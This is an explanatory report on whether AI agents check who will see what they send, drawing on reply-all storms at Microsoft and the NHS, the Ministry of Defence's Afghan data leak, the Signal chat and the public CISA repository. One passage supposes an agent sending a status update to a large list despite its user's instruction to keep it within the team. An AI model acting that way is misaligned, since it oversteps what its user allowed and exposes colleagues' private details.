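# Whether AI agents check who will see what they send or publish

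## How a message reaches people its sender did not see

An AI agent is a language model that not only answers questions but also acts through tools, for example by sending email, posting in work chats or pushing code to a repository. Each of these actions shows words or files to other people. Whether an action does harm can depend on who those people are, and the text of a message seldom shows who will see it.

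Suppose an agent writes a status update saying that the database move has slipped to Thursday, a supplier is late, and one engineer is off sick. Nobody minds if the agent sends it to a group address for eight colleagues. But if it sends the update to a group address for four thousand people, some of them contractors, it tells them all about the engineer's health. The two addresses may differ by a single word, and neither shows how many people it reaches.

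The audience of a message or file is everyone who can read it, now or later, which is often more people than the sender had in mind. A hidden recipient is a member of the audience whom the sender does not see when sending. A sender does an audience check by looking up recipients, membership or visibility before sending, posting or sharing. For the status update, one query about the size of the list would have been enough.

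There are three ways a message can reach people its sender did not see. A mail server can replace one address with thousands (expansion), a setting can open a file to more readers than its writer expects (visibility), and a channel can have members from outside the organisation (membership).

### Expansion

A distribution list, also called an alias or group address, is one address that a mail system turns into many recipients. The sender doesn't see this expansion because every email carries two sets of addresses. Readers see the header, which includes the To and Cc lines, but servers deliver mail using a separate envelope that readers never see. *SMTP* (Klensin, 2008), the standard for passing mail from server to server, describes expansion as a change to the envelope alone. The server replaces the list address with the members' addresses and leaves the header as it was, so the sender and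 every recipient still see only the list address in the To line.

Klensin distinguishes an alias from a list in the strict sense. For an alias, the server changes only the recipients, but for a list it also changes the return address. Error messages then go to the list's administrator, because the original sender has no control over who is on the list and finds the errors annoying. As a result, the sender doesn't see the bounces from dead mailboxes, which on a large list could have given some idea of its size after the message was sent.

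Microsoft's *Recipient resolution in Exchange Server* describes how the company's mail server for organisations expands group addresses after the sender has pressed send. The message first enters a queue. A component called the categorizer then looks up each address in the organisation's directory, checks the number of recipients against the sender's limit, and replaces each group with its members, making further passes where groups contain other groups. The message then goes out for delivery. Because the limit applies to the count before expansion, an address for four thousand people counts as one recipient, and the limit does not stop mass mailing through even the largest lists. Administrators can prevent this only if they have restricted who may write to the group.

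Lists inside lists make the audience even harder to work out. In Microsoft's example, group A contains groups B and C, and B also contains C, so everyone in C gets the message twice. An employee who looked up A would see only two entries, B and C. *Sendmail, 3rd Edition* (Costales, 2002), a manual for an older mail server, describes lists whose members include lists at other sites, so that even the administrator of the first list may be unable to count the final readers. An Exchange mailbox can also forward everything to an outside address, which would give a list of eight employees a ninth reader who appears on no membership list. In its support advice, IBM also points to mail flow rules, which can redirect a message or blind-copy extra people regardless of the group's membership.

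Some lists have no fixed membership. A dynamic distribution group selects its members by applying a filter to the directory, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026) mentions "All mailboxes" as one of the ready-made filters. Exchange Online, the hosted version of the server, used to run the filter only when someone sent a message, so the sender could not know who would receive it, according to a notice on the IT news site Petri. Since a change in 2022, the system has stored the list of members and refreshed it every 24 hours, as Microsoft's *Modern Dynamic Distribution Groups in Exchange Online* explains. Someone who has left a department may therefore keep receiving its mail for up to a day.

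Microsoft promised that senders would now know "exactly to whom the message is being sent", but the method it documents for viewing the recipients is an administrator's command. In a forum thread called *MDDGs*, a user reported that trying to expand such a group in Outlook produced an error in the desktop program and no response in the web version, although the administrator's portal showed that the group had members. This is one user's experience and may have been a local fault. Still, a system can hold a complete list of recipients without giving the sender a way to see it.

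Some of this concealment is deliberate. The mail protocol's EXPN command asks a server for the members of a list. Klensin notes that spammers began using it to harvest addresses, and allows sites to disable it or restrict it to users who have logged in. Microsoft likewise lets administrators suppress delivery reports for a group, since a report might disclose who belongs to it. Hiding a list's members protects their privacy but makes it harder for senders to check their audience, and many systems prioritise the members' privacy.

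### Visibility and membership

A repository, document or channel has a visibility setting, which makes it private, internal, link-only or public. The setting is already in place when a writer saves something there, and it determines who can see what was saved. Private items are open only to people an owner has let in. Internal items are open to everyone in the organisation, which may be a dozen people or tens of thousands. Public items are open to anyone on the internet.

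Link-only access uses an unlisted link, which opens for anyone who has it but is not advertised or indexed by search engines. The link can spread through chats, emails and browser histories, and anyone who has it can pass it on without the owner knowing. Although it feels private because a stranger will not guess the address, its audience is in practice everyone it reaches, and nobody keeps a list of those people.

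The writer can miss all this because saving works the same way whoever can see the result. The same command uploads a change to a private code repository or a public one, and the files look identical on the writer's own machine. Someone who has since left may have chosen the repository's visibility setting years ago. The definition of audience includes "or later" because the setting can also change after the writer saves. If an owner makes a private repository public, the new readers also get the old files and, where the repository keeps its history, versions that someone thought they had deleted.

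A similar problem arises in chat when a sender doesn't know who belongs to a channel. The channel's name, often that of a project, gives little indication of who its members are. Some may be external members, meaning people from outside the organisation who can read one of its channels, lists or documents, such as a contractor with a guest account or the staff of a partner firm that shares the channel. Microsoft (2026) announced two controls for Teams group chats that include people from other organisations. They would let administrators limit such chats to approved outsiders and would remove participants who do not comply. Both are off by default, so the looser rules continue to apply unless an organisation changes the settings.

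Channels also differ from mail in that many chat tools let people who join later read earlier messages, whereas a mail server fixes the recipients when it delivers. A sender can check a channel's members, find only colleagues, and post a message that an outsider joins and reads three months later. Checking the audience before sending can't rule that out. It can at most show whether the channel allows outsiders to join.

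### To, Cc, Bcc and reply-all

The address fields of an email determine what the recipients know about one another. In *Internet Message Format* (Resnick, 2008), the standard for how a message is laid out, To holds the primary recipients, Cc ("carbon copy") holds others who are to receive the message though it may not be directed at them, and Bcc ("blind carbon copy") holds recipients whose addresses the others are not to see. The sending program removes the Bcc line from the copies that the To and Cc recipients get. Those recipients see neither the people who were blind-copied nor the individual members of a distribution list.

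Reply-all takes its recipients from the original message's header. Under Resnick's rules, the reply may go to the original author and every address in the To and Cc fields, though each mail program's makers decide how to implement this. If one of those addresses is a distribution list, the server expands it again, so a thank-you meant for one colleague can reach four thousand people because the sender pressed one button. People on the Bcc line don't get the reply, because the person replying never had their addresses. If one of them presses reply-all, everyone else learns that there was a blind copy.

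Showing who receives an email can disclose sensitive information about them, whatever the email contains. This is the first point of *Email and security* (2023), guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator. The guidance gives the example of an NHS trust that in 2019 told patients about an art competition and put all their addresses in the To field. Nothing in the announcement was private, but everyone on the list was a patient of the same clinic, and the regulator fined the trust. In a second case, a charity sent an agenda to the 105 members of an HIV advisory board with their addresses visible, and one recipient could identify at least four of the others.

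The ICO reports hundreds of breaches caused by misuse of the Bcc field, and Business Wales' *data storage sharing and security danger using bcc emails* lists the mistake among the top breaches reported to the regulator every year. The ICO does not think using Bcc more carefully is enough. For sensitive mail, it recommends bulk-mail services or mail merge, which send each person a separate message, so putting addresses in the wrong field cannot expose every recipient's address. Senders therefore need to consider both who will read a message and what the readers will learn about each other.

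### Why sending is hard to undo

The mail protocol has no command for taking a message back. Klensin writes that when a receiving server answers "250 OK", it accepts responsibility for delivering the message. From then on, a copy is on a machine the sender may not control. The "recall" feature in mail programs sends the recipient's system a request to delete its copy.

Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023) shows how much the success of a recall depends on that system. In the older version, the recipient's copy of Outlook for Windows deleted the message, so the program had to be open. The message also had to be unread and still in the inbox. The post gives the average success rate as about 50% in its text and 40% in its table, so the exact figure is unreliable. The newer version deletes the message from the mailbox in Microsoft's data centre, even if the recipient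 has read it, and Microsoft claims a success rate above 90%. In a comment under one of its posts, Microsoft appears to claim 98% success across "millions" of recalled messages a day.

The vendor reported these numbers itself and counted a recall as a success if the message was deleted, even if the recipient had already read it. Recall also does not reach copies that a recipient forwarded, by hand or through an inbox rule, or messages in mailboxes on an organisation's own servers. According to the comment, fewer than 0.02% of the failures involved a recipient outside the organisation. This figure offers little reassurance, because recall did not work on outside mail at all, so people had little reason to try it.

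Microsoft extended message recall to mail between organisations in the summer of 2026. Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) announced that one organisation on its service could recall mail it had sent to another if the receiving organisation had already switched the feature on and put the sender's organisation on its list of trusted organisations. The feature is off by default, and the sender will usually not know whether the recipient's administrator has set it up. Microsoft planned to complete the rollout by early September, and its roadmap listed the feature as "rolling out" (Microsoft, 2026). Office 365 for IT Pros notes that the sender can do nothing about mail to a Gmail or Proton address.

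Delaying a message works better than recalling it. The ICO suggests holding outgoing mail so that the sender can correct a mistake before the message leaves the organisation's system. This helps only if someone notices the mistake during the delay, and an agent that never checked who would see the message has no particular reason to notice.

Publication is harder to reverse than mail. Anyone who can open a public page can save it, search engines and web archives routinely copy pages, and cloning a code repository normally copies its history along with the current files. Deleting the original or making it private, even a minute later, does not remove those copies, and the owner cannot find out how many there are.

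### Three kinds of failure, and four questions

When a message reaches the wrong people, the sender may have made any of several mistakes, and the remedy depends on which one. The status update can serve as an example of each.

The agent may have thought the address belonged to a small team when it was a mailing list with four thousand members. In that case, checking who would receive the message could have changed the outcome.

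The agent may instead have known that the list had four thousand members but misjudged what they may see, because it treated a line about sick leave as ordinary team news. Looking up the list again would not prevent this error. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity can describe it. Under that theory, a flow of information is proper when it fits the norms of its setting, including norms about who receives it. An engineer can properly tell the team about an illness, but it can be improper for the team to pass on the same news, word for word, to the whole company.

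The agent may instead have known who was on the large list and sent the update there anyway, even though its user had told it to keep the update within the team. In that case, the remedy has to enforce the instruction, for example with a tool that cannot send outside the team, because the failure did not come from a missing look-up or a poor sense of privacy.

Some cases are harder to classify. A sender may have had the member count on the screen and not taken it in. That still counts as not knowing, although it is less excusable than having had no count to see. An agent's log can help because it records which look-ups the agent made and what they returned, but it cannot show whether the model used a number it had received.

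Four questions draw out the facts that such a judgement needs:

1. What was visible? A person in a mail program may see a group's name, its size and a warning. An agent that calls a "send" function with the same address may see only the address and a reply that the message has gone.
2. What could the sender have looked up? A list whose members only an administrator can read is, for most senders, a list that nobody can check. The sender can then ask someone, choose a narrower address or hold the message back.
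3. Who chose the destination? If the user named the list, an audience check is a second look at somebody else's decision. If the agent picked the address from a directory, or a default setting supplied it, there may have been no first look.
4. What could anyone reverse? A post in an internal channel may come down in time, while a public repository may have copies within minutes. The less anyone can take back, the more a check before sending is worth.

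## Reply-all storms at Microsoft and the NHS

A reply-all storm begins when a message reaches a large distribution list and some recipients reply to everyone on it. The mail system delivers each reply to the whole list, so if r of the N members reply to all once, it makes (1 + r) × N deliveries, including those of the original message. Fifty replies on a list of 4,000 produce 204,000 deliveries.

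Staff close to the reply-all storms at Microsoft in 1997 and England's National Health Service (NHS) in 2016 left fairly detailed accounts of them. Both storms began with a trivial message that disclosed nothing sensitive, and the damage came from the number of people who received it and replied.

### Bedlam DL3

In 1997 a developer in Microsoft's internal IT group was building a tool for communicating with employees. He made several distribution lists for it, each with about a quarter of the company's mailboxes, and named them "Bedlam" plus a number. Larry Osterman tells this story in Microsoft's *Me Too!* (2004), a post on the Exchange mail server team's blog. Bliss (2013), who was writing Exchange training courses at Microsoft at the time, gives a slightly different account in *I Survived Bedlam3*. He says the IT department used the lists to assign employees to security groups and never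 meant anyone to send mail to them.

On the morning of 14 October 1997, the date Bliss gives, a Microsoft employee checked which email lists they were on and found one they didn't recognise, Bedlam DL3. They emailed the whole list, which had about 13,000 members, to ask why they were on it and to be removed. Some members replied to all with "Me too!", and others replied to all telling everyone to stop replying to all.

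Osterman's post gives the size of the list as 13,000 in most places and 25,000 in two sentences. The 13,000 figure is more credible because his calculations use it and Bliss gives it too.

The total that both men report, roughly 15 million messages in about an hour, is an estimate. Osterman assumed that 1,000 people replied to all, which makes 13 million deliveries, and that 200 of them had set their mail programs to request receipts. Each of those 200 would have got 13,000 receipts, which adds 2.6 million messages. Bliss's figure probably comes from the same calculation, since he refers readers to an earlier account and neither man cites a count from the servers. Osterman also writes that people replied "almost to a person". If he meant that literally, the replies alone would have made about 169 million deliveries.

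His estimate of the data involved, 195 gigabytes, is even less reliable. He assumes that each server held 10% of a message's recipients and calculates this as 130 people, but 130 is 1% of 13,000. Using 10% would make the result about ten times as large.

Osterman writes that Exchange could easily handle 15 million messages, and that the bigger problem was their size, because each one carried a long list of actual recipients in its envelope. A bug worsened the problem by crashing the component that passed mail between servers whenever a message had more than 8,000 recipients, but only after the component had processed the first 8,000. When it restarted, the message was still waiting, so it sent the message to the same 8,000 people and crashed again, while the other 5,000 got nothing. Bliss was not on the list, but his mail stopped moving too because he used the same servers.

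Engineers fixed the bug and tried to clear the queues, and the system took about two days to recover. The team then had T-shirts made that said "I survived Bedlam DL3" on the front. The back said "Me Too!" and, by Osterman's account, listed the email address of everyone who had replied.

### NHSmail, 14 November 2016

The fullest account of the NHS storm is an incident paper in *Agenda* (2017), a set of board papers from NHS Digital, which ran the health service's shared IT. A local administrator of NHSmail, the service's email system, created a dynamic distribution list, which selects its members by a rule. She wanted it to cover the staff of one Commissioning Support Unit, which provides support services to other parts of the NHS, and she correctly chose the rule "only in my organisation". Because of a configuration error, the software instead applied a rule for all of England, so the list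 contained all 840,000 NHSmail accounts there. NHS Digital accepts that the administrator could not have known.

Her email was apparently a test. One member of staff said it was blank, according to iTnews' *UK health service email crippled by giant reply-all chain*. In an alert quoted in Pulse's *GPs suffer email issues after NHS worker accidentally messages everyone*, NHS Digital mentioned "several test emails" and said recipients had made things worse by replying.

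NHS Digital's monitoring team noticed the surge within minutes, but between 08:29 and 09:45 the system received about 500 million emails, compared with three to five million on an average day. Accenture, the contractor that ran the service, disabled reply-all for the message, deleted the list and stopped administrators from changing lists of this kind.

The backlog delayed mail for most of the day, though the servers did not crash. NHS Digital says the queue had cleared by the following morning, but East of England Ambulance Service's notice to staff, *Problems with NHSMail accounts*, shows that some users were still struggling that day. A doctor quoted in BBC News' *NHS send-to-all email causes turmoil* called the disruption a potential risk to patients, because NHSmail was the doctor's only secure way to send and receive information about them.

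The formula gives a rough estimate of how few people replied. Dividing 500 million emails by 840,000 recipients gives about 595 messages to the whole list. That is the first message and some 594 replies, or about one reply for every 1,400 people on the list. The true number of reply-alls was probably lower, because NHS Digital's total also includes automated responses and the morning's normal mail. The estimate is consistent with the doctor's remark to the BBC that "hundreds of people" had been replying to all.

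Lower totals also circulated. On the day, Silicon UK quoted a Twitter user who put the number at 186 million, from 1.2 million people receiving about 151 emails each. Those numbers multiply to 181 million, and NHS Digital counted only 840,000 accounts. The next day, Digital Health News' *Severe NHSmail delays should have eased* gave more than 250 million, based on reports from people who had received over 300 reply-alls. Both figures are based on what individuals had received, and much of the mail may still have been queued. NHS Digital could see the traffic itself, so its 500 million is the best of the three, though it is a round number. The sources are less consistent on timing, as NHS Digital's *Minutes of Board Meetings* (2017) record that the emails went out "within one day", while the incident paper gives 76 minutes.

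### The first sender and the repliers

Bliss thinks the employee who wrote to Bedlam DL3 should have looked up the list's owner or asked someone in IT. This is fair, though the mistake was easy to make, since the employee saw a strange name and had no sign that a quarter of the company was on the list. Writing to the owner would have prevented the storm even if the owner had never mentioned the list's size, because only one person would have received the question.

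The NHS administrator is harder to fault, because she had thought about her audience and chosen a setting that should have limited it. Digital Health News' *500m emails flood NHS during #replyallgate* (2017) reports that she expected fewer than 20 people to get the email. That may be a misreading, since NHS Digital's paper gives "fewer than 20" as the number of recipients that repliers could see. Either way, she needed to know how many members the software had actually selected, and NHS Digital does not mention any way for her to see that before sending.

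The people who replied had more evidence about their audience than the first sender did. When the first "Me too!" arrived from a stranger, everyone on the list had some evidence that it was large and that replies went to all of it. By the twentieth, the evidence was strong, and nobody had to search a directory to find it. People who replied late in the storm made a different mistake from the first sender's, because they had this evidence in their inboxes and either didn't take it in or didn't act on it.

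NHS Digital nevertheless cleared the repliers of blame, because they could see only a few recipients and could not have known that they were writing to every account in England. It added only that the incident showed a general need for training about replying to all on a list. This defence works for the early repliers but is less convincing for those who replied after their inboxes had filled with complaints from strangers. Some users did realise how many people the replies were reaching. One, quoted in Digital Health News' *Whoops, I sent an email to 840,000 NHS accounts*, begged colleagues to stop because every reply-all generated another 840,000 emails.

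A request to be removed is particularly effective at keeping a storm going. It goes to thousands of people who cannot change the list, and from it they learn that they are on a list they never asked to join. Some of them then want to leave too, and they ask in the same way. Asking people to stop generates as many deliveries as replying "Me too!", and on Bedlam DL3 each plea added another 13,000.

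Read receipts also add to the load. A reply-all that requests them can produce up to N receipts on top of its N deliveries, doubling the number of messages. The receipts go only to the person who requested them, so they don't provoke further replies from the list.

Technical knowledge does little to prevent reply-all storms. Microsoft's *The Frustrations with Social Engineering, Even in Support* describes a fax that someone forwarded to a generically named address that turned out to reach thousands of employees. One recipient replied to all that the fax wasn't meant for them, and many "Me too" replies followed. The writer, who had joined the company shortly before Bedlam DL3, thought that people "technical" enough to know better were as guilty as anyone.

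Sometimes the first message includes an instruction to reply to all. Microsoft's *The cries of "Oh no!" emerge from each office as the realization* (2012) describes an email in which the IT department told a large list of recipients to check the name of their server and "Reply to All" if it had the wrong form. The veterans saw at once what would happen. The people who replied to all were following instructions, and the fault lay with whoever wrote them.

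### Blocking the replies

In 2020, Microsoft added a feature to Exchange Online that automatically detects and blocks bursts of reply-alls in one email thread (Microsoft, *Reply All Storm Protection in Exchange Online*, 2020). Once it detects a storm, it rejects further reply-alls to that thread and tells each sender that their message was not delivered. At first, 10 reply-alls to more than 5,000 recipients within 60 minutes triggered the block, which lasted four hours.

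Microsoft's *Reply All Storm Protection Customizable Settings* (2021) lowered the threshold and let each organisation adjust it. The post, last updated in March 2023, lists these settings:

| Setting | Default | Range administrators can choose |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | On | On or off |
| Minimum recipients | 2,500 | 1,000 to 5,000 |
| Minimum reply-alls | 10 | 2 to 20 |
| Detection window | 60 minutes | Fixed |
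| Length of block | 6 hours | 1 to 24 hours |

Microsoft program manager Kevin Shaughnessy wrote in a comment on the feature that it relies only on the number of replies, the number of recipients and the time. Because it does not read the messages, it treats ten people congratulating a colleague the same as ten people demanding to be removed. Shaughnessy warned that a threshold below five replies would probably block too many legitimate conversations.

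The same concern about false alarms sets the minimum list size. Microsoft's *New Reply-all Storm Protection Report, Settings UI, and Alert Policy* (2022) added reports and an alert for administrators, and in the comments a customer asked for a minimum of 250 recipients. Microsoft replied that most legitimate conversations take place on lists of 500 or fewer, so false alarms would cancel out the benefit. It acknowledged that this leaves organisations with fewer than 1,000 users unprotected. A storm on a list of 900 people, for example, would not be blocked however long it lasted.

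On a very large list, the block could still prevent nearly all of the traffic. At the default setting, it lets through the first message and ten replies. If it had taken effect at once, that would have meant about 9.2 million deliveries on NHSmail, less than 2% of what the system received, and 143,000 on Bedlam DL3.

But the protection cannot stop the first message, which reaches every member before there are any replies to count. If that message contains something private, everyone on the list already has it, and the block only spares them the replies. The feature also doesn't react to a slow storm of nine replies an hour. And since the block applies to a thread, a new message to the same list would presumably get through.

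Stopping the first message requires an earlier control. After Bedlam DL3, Microsoft gave Exchange a limit on the number of recipients per message, which Osterman says "neatly prevents" a repeat. That seems too optimistic, at least for later versions of Exchange, because Microsoft counts a distribution list as one recipient, so an email addressed only to Bedlam DL3 would pass. The NHSmail design required strict controls on the volume of any single email from a user or local administrator, but Accenture had not yet delivered them by the time of the test message. Such a limit would have stopped that message if it counted the members of the list.

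The other early control is to restrict who may post. Holmes, in *The perils of BCC*, recommends this for lists that people are added to without choosing to join, such as organisation-wide lists. He opposes suppressing replies on discussion lists, where a long thread shows that members are interested. Nobody had chosen to join the list in either storm, so his recommendation applies to both. A restriction would have stopped the Bedlam employee's first message. It would probably not have stopped the NHS administrator's, since she had created the list and would have been allowed to post, but it would have blocked the replies. NHS Digital later went further and let only Accenture's helpdesk create dynamic lists, through an approval process.

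Microsoft also hid the Bedlam lists from employees, according to Bliss. This removes the temptation to write to them but makes it harder for anyone to find out which lists they are on.

### When the repliers are machines

Automated responses were part of the NHS storm, though NHS Digital does not say how large a part. At Microsoft in 2006, they made up nearly all the emails. Microsoft's *It's Bedlam all over again…* (2006) describes an internal list of 2,500 people with incorrect permissions that let every member send mail in the list's name. One member sent a message with the list as both sender and recipient, noticed the mistake, and tried to recall the message. Under the old recall system, each recipient's copy of Outlook sent the sender a report of whether the recall had succeeded. Because the sender was the list, 2,500 copies of Outlook each sent a report to 2,500 people, generating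 6.25 million emails.

Mail was delayed for several hours, but the servers kept running. The list was about security, and its members made the problem slightly worse by emailing it with guesses about who was testing the company's mail servers.

The reports did not set off further reports, so this storm was not a loop, and it ended once every program had answered. An AI agent told to answer every incoming message has no such limit unless someone builds one in. Suppose three agents are on a list of 4,000 people, and each replies to all whenever a message arrives from anyone else. A person's first message draws three replies. Each reply draws two more, so the number doubles each round. After ten rounds the agents have sent 3,069 replies, and the system has made more than 12 million deliveries. Two agents would keep sending two replies per round indefinitely.

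This example is a calculation, not a recorded incident, and many systems would cut the exchange short. Microsoft's protection, at its default settings, would activate during the third round. But the example shows how agents could be worse than people. The NHS storm happened because hundreds of people decided to reply, and most people in both storms never did. An agent that follows its instructions replies every time, including to the pleas to stop. Later human repliers could also see their inboxes filling up, but an agent can't if a program starts it afresh for each email and shows it only that email.

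A reader of the 2006 post suggested banning automated replies to big lists. The author asked how big a list would have to be for the ban to apply, and pointed out that some mail programs cannot determine a list's size. An agent with access to the directory could look up the size, if the organisation allows it. An easier rule is to reply only to the sender, which keeps the number of messages small whatever the size of the list. That rule would still have failed in 2006, because the recall reports did go only to the sender. An agent following it would also have to check that the sender's address belongs to a single person.

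## The Afghan data leak, the Signal chat and the "Private CISA" repository

Three exposures between 2022 and 2026 involved far less traffic than the reply-all storms but revealed much more dangerous information: the names of Afghans at risk from the Taliban, the plans for an air strike, and the passwords to a government agency's computers. Each time, someone relied on a name or on familiarity when they could have checked. The spreadsheet seemed to be a short list, the phone number was saved under a colleague's name, and the repository had "Private" in its title.

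### A list of 150 people that held 18,700

Britain's Ministry of Defence set up the Afghan Relocations and Assistance Policy in 2021 to bring Afghans who had worked with British forces to the UK. In February 2022, military officers asked a soldier at special forces headquarters to help verify applicants' names, according to a timeline in The Guardian. He sent a spreadsheet to Afghan contacts in the UK, who passed it on to others in Afghanistan. UK Parliament's *Data security across government*, a page about a committee inquiry, mentions only one "external contact", so it is unclear how many people he sent the file to.

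The soldier thought he was sending the details of about 150 applicants, but the file held about 18,700. The rest were in hidden rows, which a spreadsheet program keeps in the file but does not display. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found this, according to Arab News' *‘Chaotic’ UK Ministry of Defense criticized over Afghan data leak*. Based on the Guardian's account, the rest of the details could instead have been on a hidden tab, a whole sheet that the program does not show.

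The published totals differ slightly. Civil Service World's *‘Serious departmental error’*, reporting on the Defence Secretary's statement to Parliament, gives 18,714 people. IDM's *Afghan Data Breach Report Exposes Systemic Failures* (2026) gives "more than 18,500", from a later report by the Defence Committee. In The Independent, Bancroft reports 33,000 lines of data, which fits either total if many applicants took up more than one line.

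Looking up the recipient would not have prevented this, because the soldier was sending the email where he meant it to go, and IDM describes the recipient as a trusted third party. He needed to check the file, which would have been fairly simple, since a list of 150 people should not have 33,000 lines. He could also have exported the 150 records to a new file and counted the lines in that.

Whether an AI agent would have noticed the extra rows depends on how it handled the spreadsheet. Hiding a row changes only the display, so an agent that read the file through code would normally have got every row, and could have noticed the extra ones by comparing the count with the 150 it expected. An agent that attached the file by name without opening it would have seen none of the contents, which is less than the soldier saw.

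The soldier might have foreseen part of the wider audience, because people asked to verify a list of names may well show it to others who know those names, and some of the people who could vouch for these applicants were in Afghanistan. Asking the contacts what they would do with the list might have given him a reason to send less, but it would not have told him about the hidden rows.

### Eighteen months without an alarm

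The ministry did not discover the leak until August 2023, about a year and a half later. According to the ICO (2025), it then learned that an excerpt of the spreadsheet was circulating online and reported the breach to the regulator within 72 hours, as the law requires. Ben Wallace, who was Defence Secretary at the time, told the House of Commons Defence Committee that something on Facebook had alerted officials.

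The government secretly created a resettlement route for people affected by the leak. *MoD Afghan data breach was a 'foreseeable systemic failure', MPs find* (Markson, 2026) gives an estimate of 7,355 people for the route. According to a summary of the Public Accounts Committee's findings by EIN, an immigration law information service, the ministry expected the route to cost about £850 million, excluding legal costs, and 3,383 people had arrived by June 2025. If the two estimates cover the same people, the cost is about £116,000 per person.

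These figures are somewhat uncertain. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending for Parliament, reported the route's actual and expected costs but did not evaluate how the ministry managed or spent the money. The headline of Bancroft's article gives a much higher figure, £7 billion, which probably covers more than this one route.

The ministry also had a super-injunction, a court order that forbids reporting both the matter and the order itself, until the High Court lifted it in July 2025. The court's judgment (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025) cites a review that the ministry had commissioned. The review concluded that the Taliban probably already had the key information in the file, and that obtaining the file itself was unlikely to put the people in it in much more danger. This does not establish that the leak harmed nobody. The episode was probably so expensive because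 the ministry could not identify everyone who had a copy, so for nearly two years it had to plan for the worst readers it could imagine.

MPs mostly blamed the ministry. The Defence Committee, as quoted by EIN, called the breach "not simply an individual mistake, but a foreseeable systemic failure", and pointed to unsuitable tools, weak procedures and too little training. The Public Accounts Committee had already criticised the use of Excel files on a shared site for thousands of lines of personal data. This criticism seems right. The soldier made a mistake about one file, but the ministry's way of working allowed thousands of hidden records to be sent along with 150 visible ones. A database that exported only the records a user selected would not have included the hidden ones.

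A restriction on recipients might also have stopped the leak when a look-up would not have. According to Civil Service World, the official sent the file outside authorised government systems. If the ministry had blocked applicants' data from leaving those systems, the email would have failed whatever he believed the file contained. But he would then have been unable to consult outside contacts by email, even about the 150 people he meant to ask about.

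### The ministry's mistake in 2021

On 20 September 2021, five months before the spreadsheet went out, the team running the relocation scheme emailed Afghans who were eligible for evacuation and put their addresses in the To field instead of Bcc. The mistake was visible on the screen, and it disclosed the personal information of 245 people to one another. The ICO (2023) fined the ministry £350,000 and said the error could have threatened lives.

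Leigh Day, a law firm, adds that the team had sent similar emails on 7 and 13 September, bringing the total to 265 people. Fifty-five of them had thumbnail pictures on their email profiles. Two recipients replied to the entire list, and one of them gave their location. The regulator first proposed a fine of £1 million. It reduced this to £700,000 because of the ministry's response and the difficulties the team had faced, then halved it under its policy of lower fines for public bodies.

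The 2021 team knew who should get the email but overlooked what the recipients would learn about each other. Checking the address line before sending would have prevented that breach. Bancroft reports that the Public Accounts Committee found the ministry had failed to learn from several breaches over successive years. But learning only to check the address line would not have prevented the February 2022 breach, where the problem was the attachment.

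### The wrong number in the Signal chat

In March 2025, senior US officials discussed strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen in a group chat on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Mike Waltz, the national security adviser, had created the group, which included the vice president and the secretaries of state and defence. Jeffrey Goldberg, editor of The Atlantic magazine, was also in the group. The officials shared operational details in real time without noticing him, according to GZERO Media's *Signal failure*.

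An internal White House investigation traced the error to the 2024 election campaign. Goldberg had emailed the Trump campaign about a story that criticised Trump's attitude to wounded service members, and somebody forwarded the email to Brian Hughes, then a Trump spokesman. Hughes pasted its text, including a signature block with Goldberg's phone number, into a message to Waltz, whom the campaign had asked to help with its response. Pixel Envy's *White House Investigation Implicates Siri Suggestions in ‘Signalgate’* quotes this account from the Guardian.

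Waltz then saved the number under Hughes's name after a suggestion from his iPhone, according to heise online's *US journalist allegedly in secret group chat thanks to iOS function*. The phone had apparently linked the number to Hughes because it appeared in a message from him. Months later, when Waltz set up the Signal group, he meant to add Hughes but added Goldberg instead, according to the BBC's *Top US official meant to add spokesman to Houthi Signal chat*.

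The Irish Times' *How did the Atlantic editor get added to the White House Signal* (2025) attributes this account to three anonymous people who had been briefed on the White House's investigation into its own staff. Goldberg disputes part of it, saying that Waltz was lying and that the two men had talked before, according to The Independent's *New report reveals how Jeffrey Goldberg’s number got into Mike Waltz’s phone*.

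Waltz could have spoken to the journalist before and still had his number saved under someone else's name. But an earlier conversation would weaken the suggestion that he had no other reason to have the number. The explanation that the number was saved wrongly is plausible and detailed, though nobody outside the White House can test it. Either way, Waltz added someone to the chat without confirming who it was.

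If the official account is correct, checking the list of members might not have helped Waltz. Signal can show people under the names in the user's own address book, and Waltz's had Goldberg's number saved under Hughes's name, so the list might have shown exactly the people he expected. He would have needed to check the number against a source other than his phone, such as a staff directory, or ask Hughes in person whether he had received the invitation.

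An agent that has to "add Brian" to a chat would face the same difficulty. It would look up the name, get a number, and have no reason to doubt it, because the address book is usually the place to check a number. Looking it up again would return the same wrong number.

The other officials were better placed to notice him, because their phones did not necessarily contain the same mistake. Any of them could have opened the member list and asked about a name they didn't recognize. Why none of them did is guesswork. Most of them probably assumed that the national security adviser had chosen the members carefully, and in a group of officials and their staff, an unfamiliar name could easily be somebody's deputy. Goldberg could also read everything without posting, so nothing in the conversation reminded them that he was there.

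Each new message made checking who was in the Signal group seem less necessary. When a cabinet member has already posted about a strike, the next person has some reason to think the group is safe, but only if the first person checked the members, which may not have happened here. A rule that whoever first posts sensitive details must confirm every member would have made one person responsible for the check.

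Removing Goldberg would have solved only part of the problem because, as GZERO Media notes, the officials were sharing classified information on an outside app.

### The public repository called "Private-CISA"

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect government networks. On 18 May 2026, KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the news site of the journalist Brian Krebs, reported that a contractor for the agency had kept agency files in a public repository on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The repository was named "Private-CISA", but a repository's name has no effect on who can open its files.

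The repository held 844 MB of data, with 498 MB in the current files and most of the rest in the stored history. GitGuardian's *How we got a CISA GitHub leak taken down in 26 hours* (2026) lists infrastructure code, build logs, internal documentation and scripts among the contents. Folders and files had names like "All Backups" and "Important AWS Tokens.txt". GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for exposed passwords and keys, at first suspected a hoax because the names seemed too good to be true.

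One file in the repository contained administrative credentials for three accounts on GovCloud, Amazon's cloud service for US government work, and another listed plain-text usernames and passwords for dozens of internal systems. Philippe Caturegli, founder of the security consultancy Seralys, tested the cloud keys and found that they worked. He told KrebsOnSecurity that the passwords for CISA's store of software packages would have let an attacker plant a back door in programs the agency built later.

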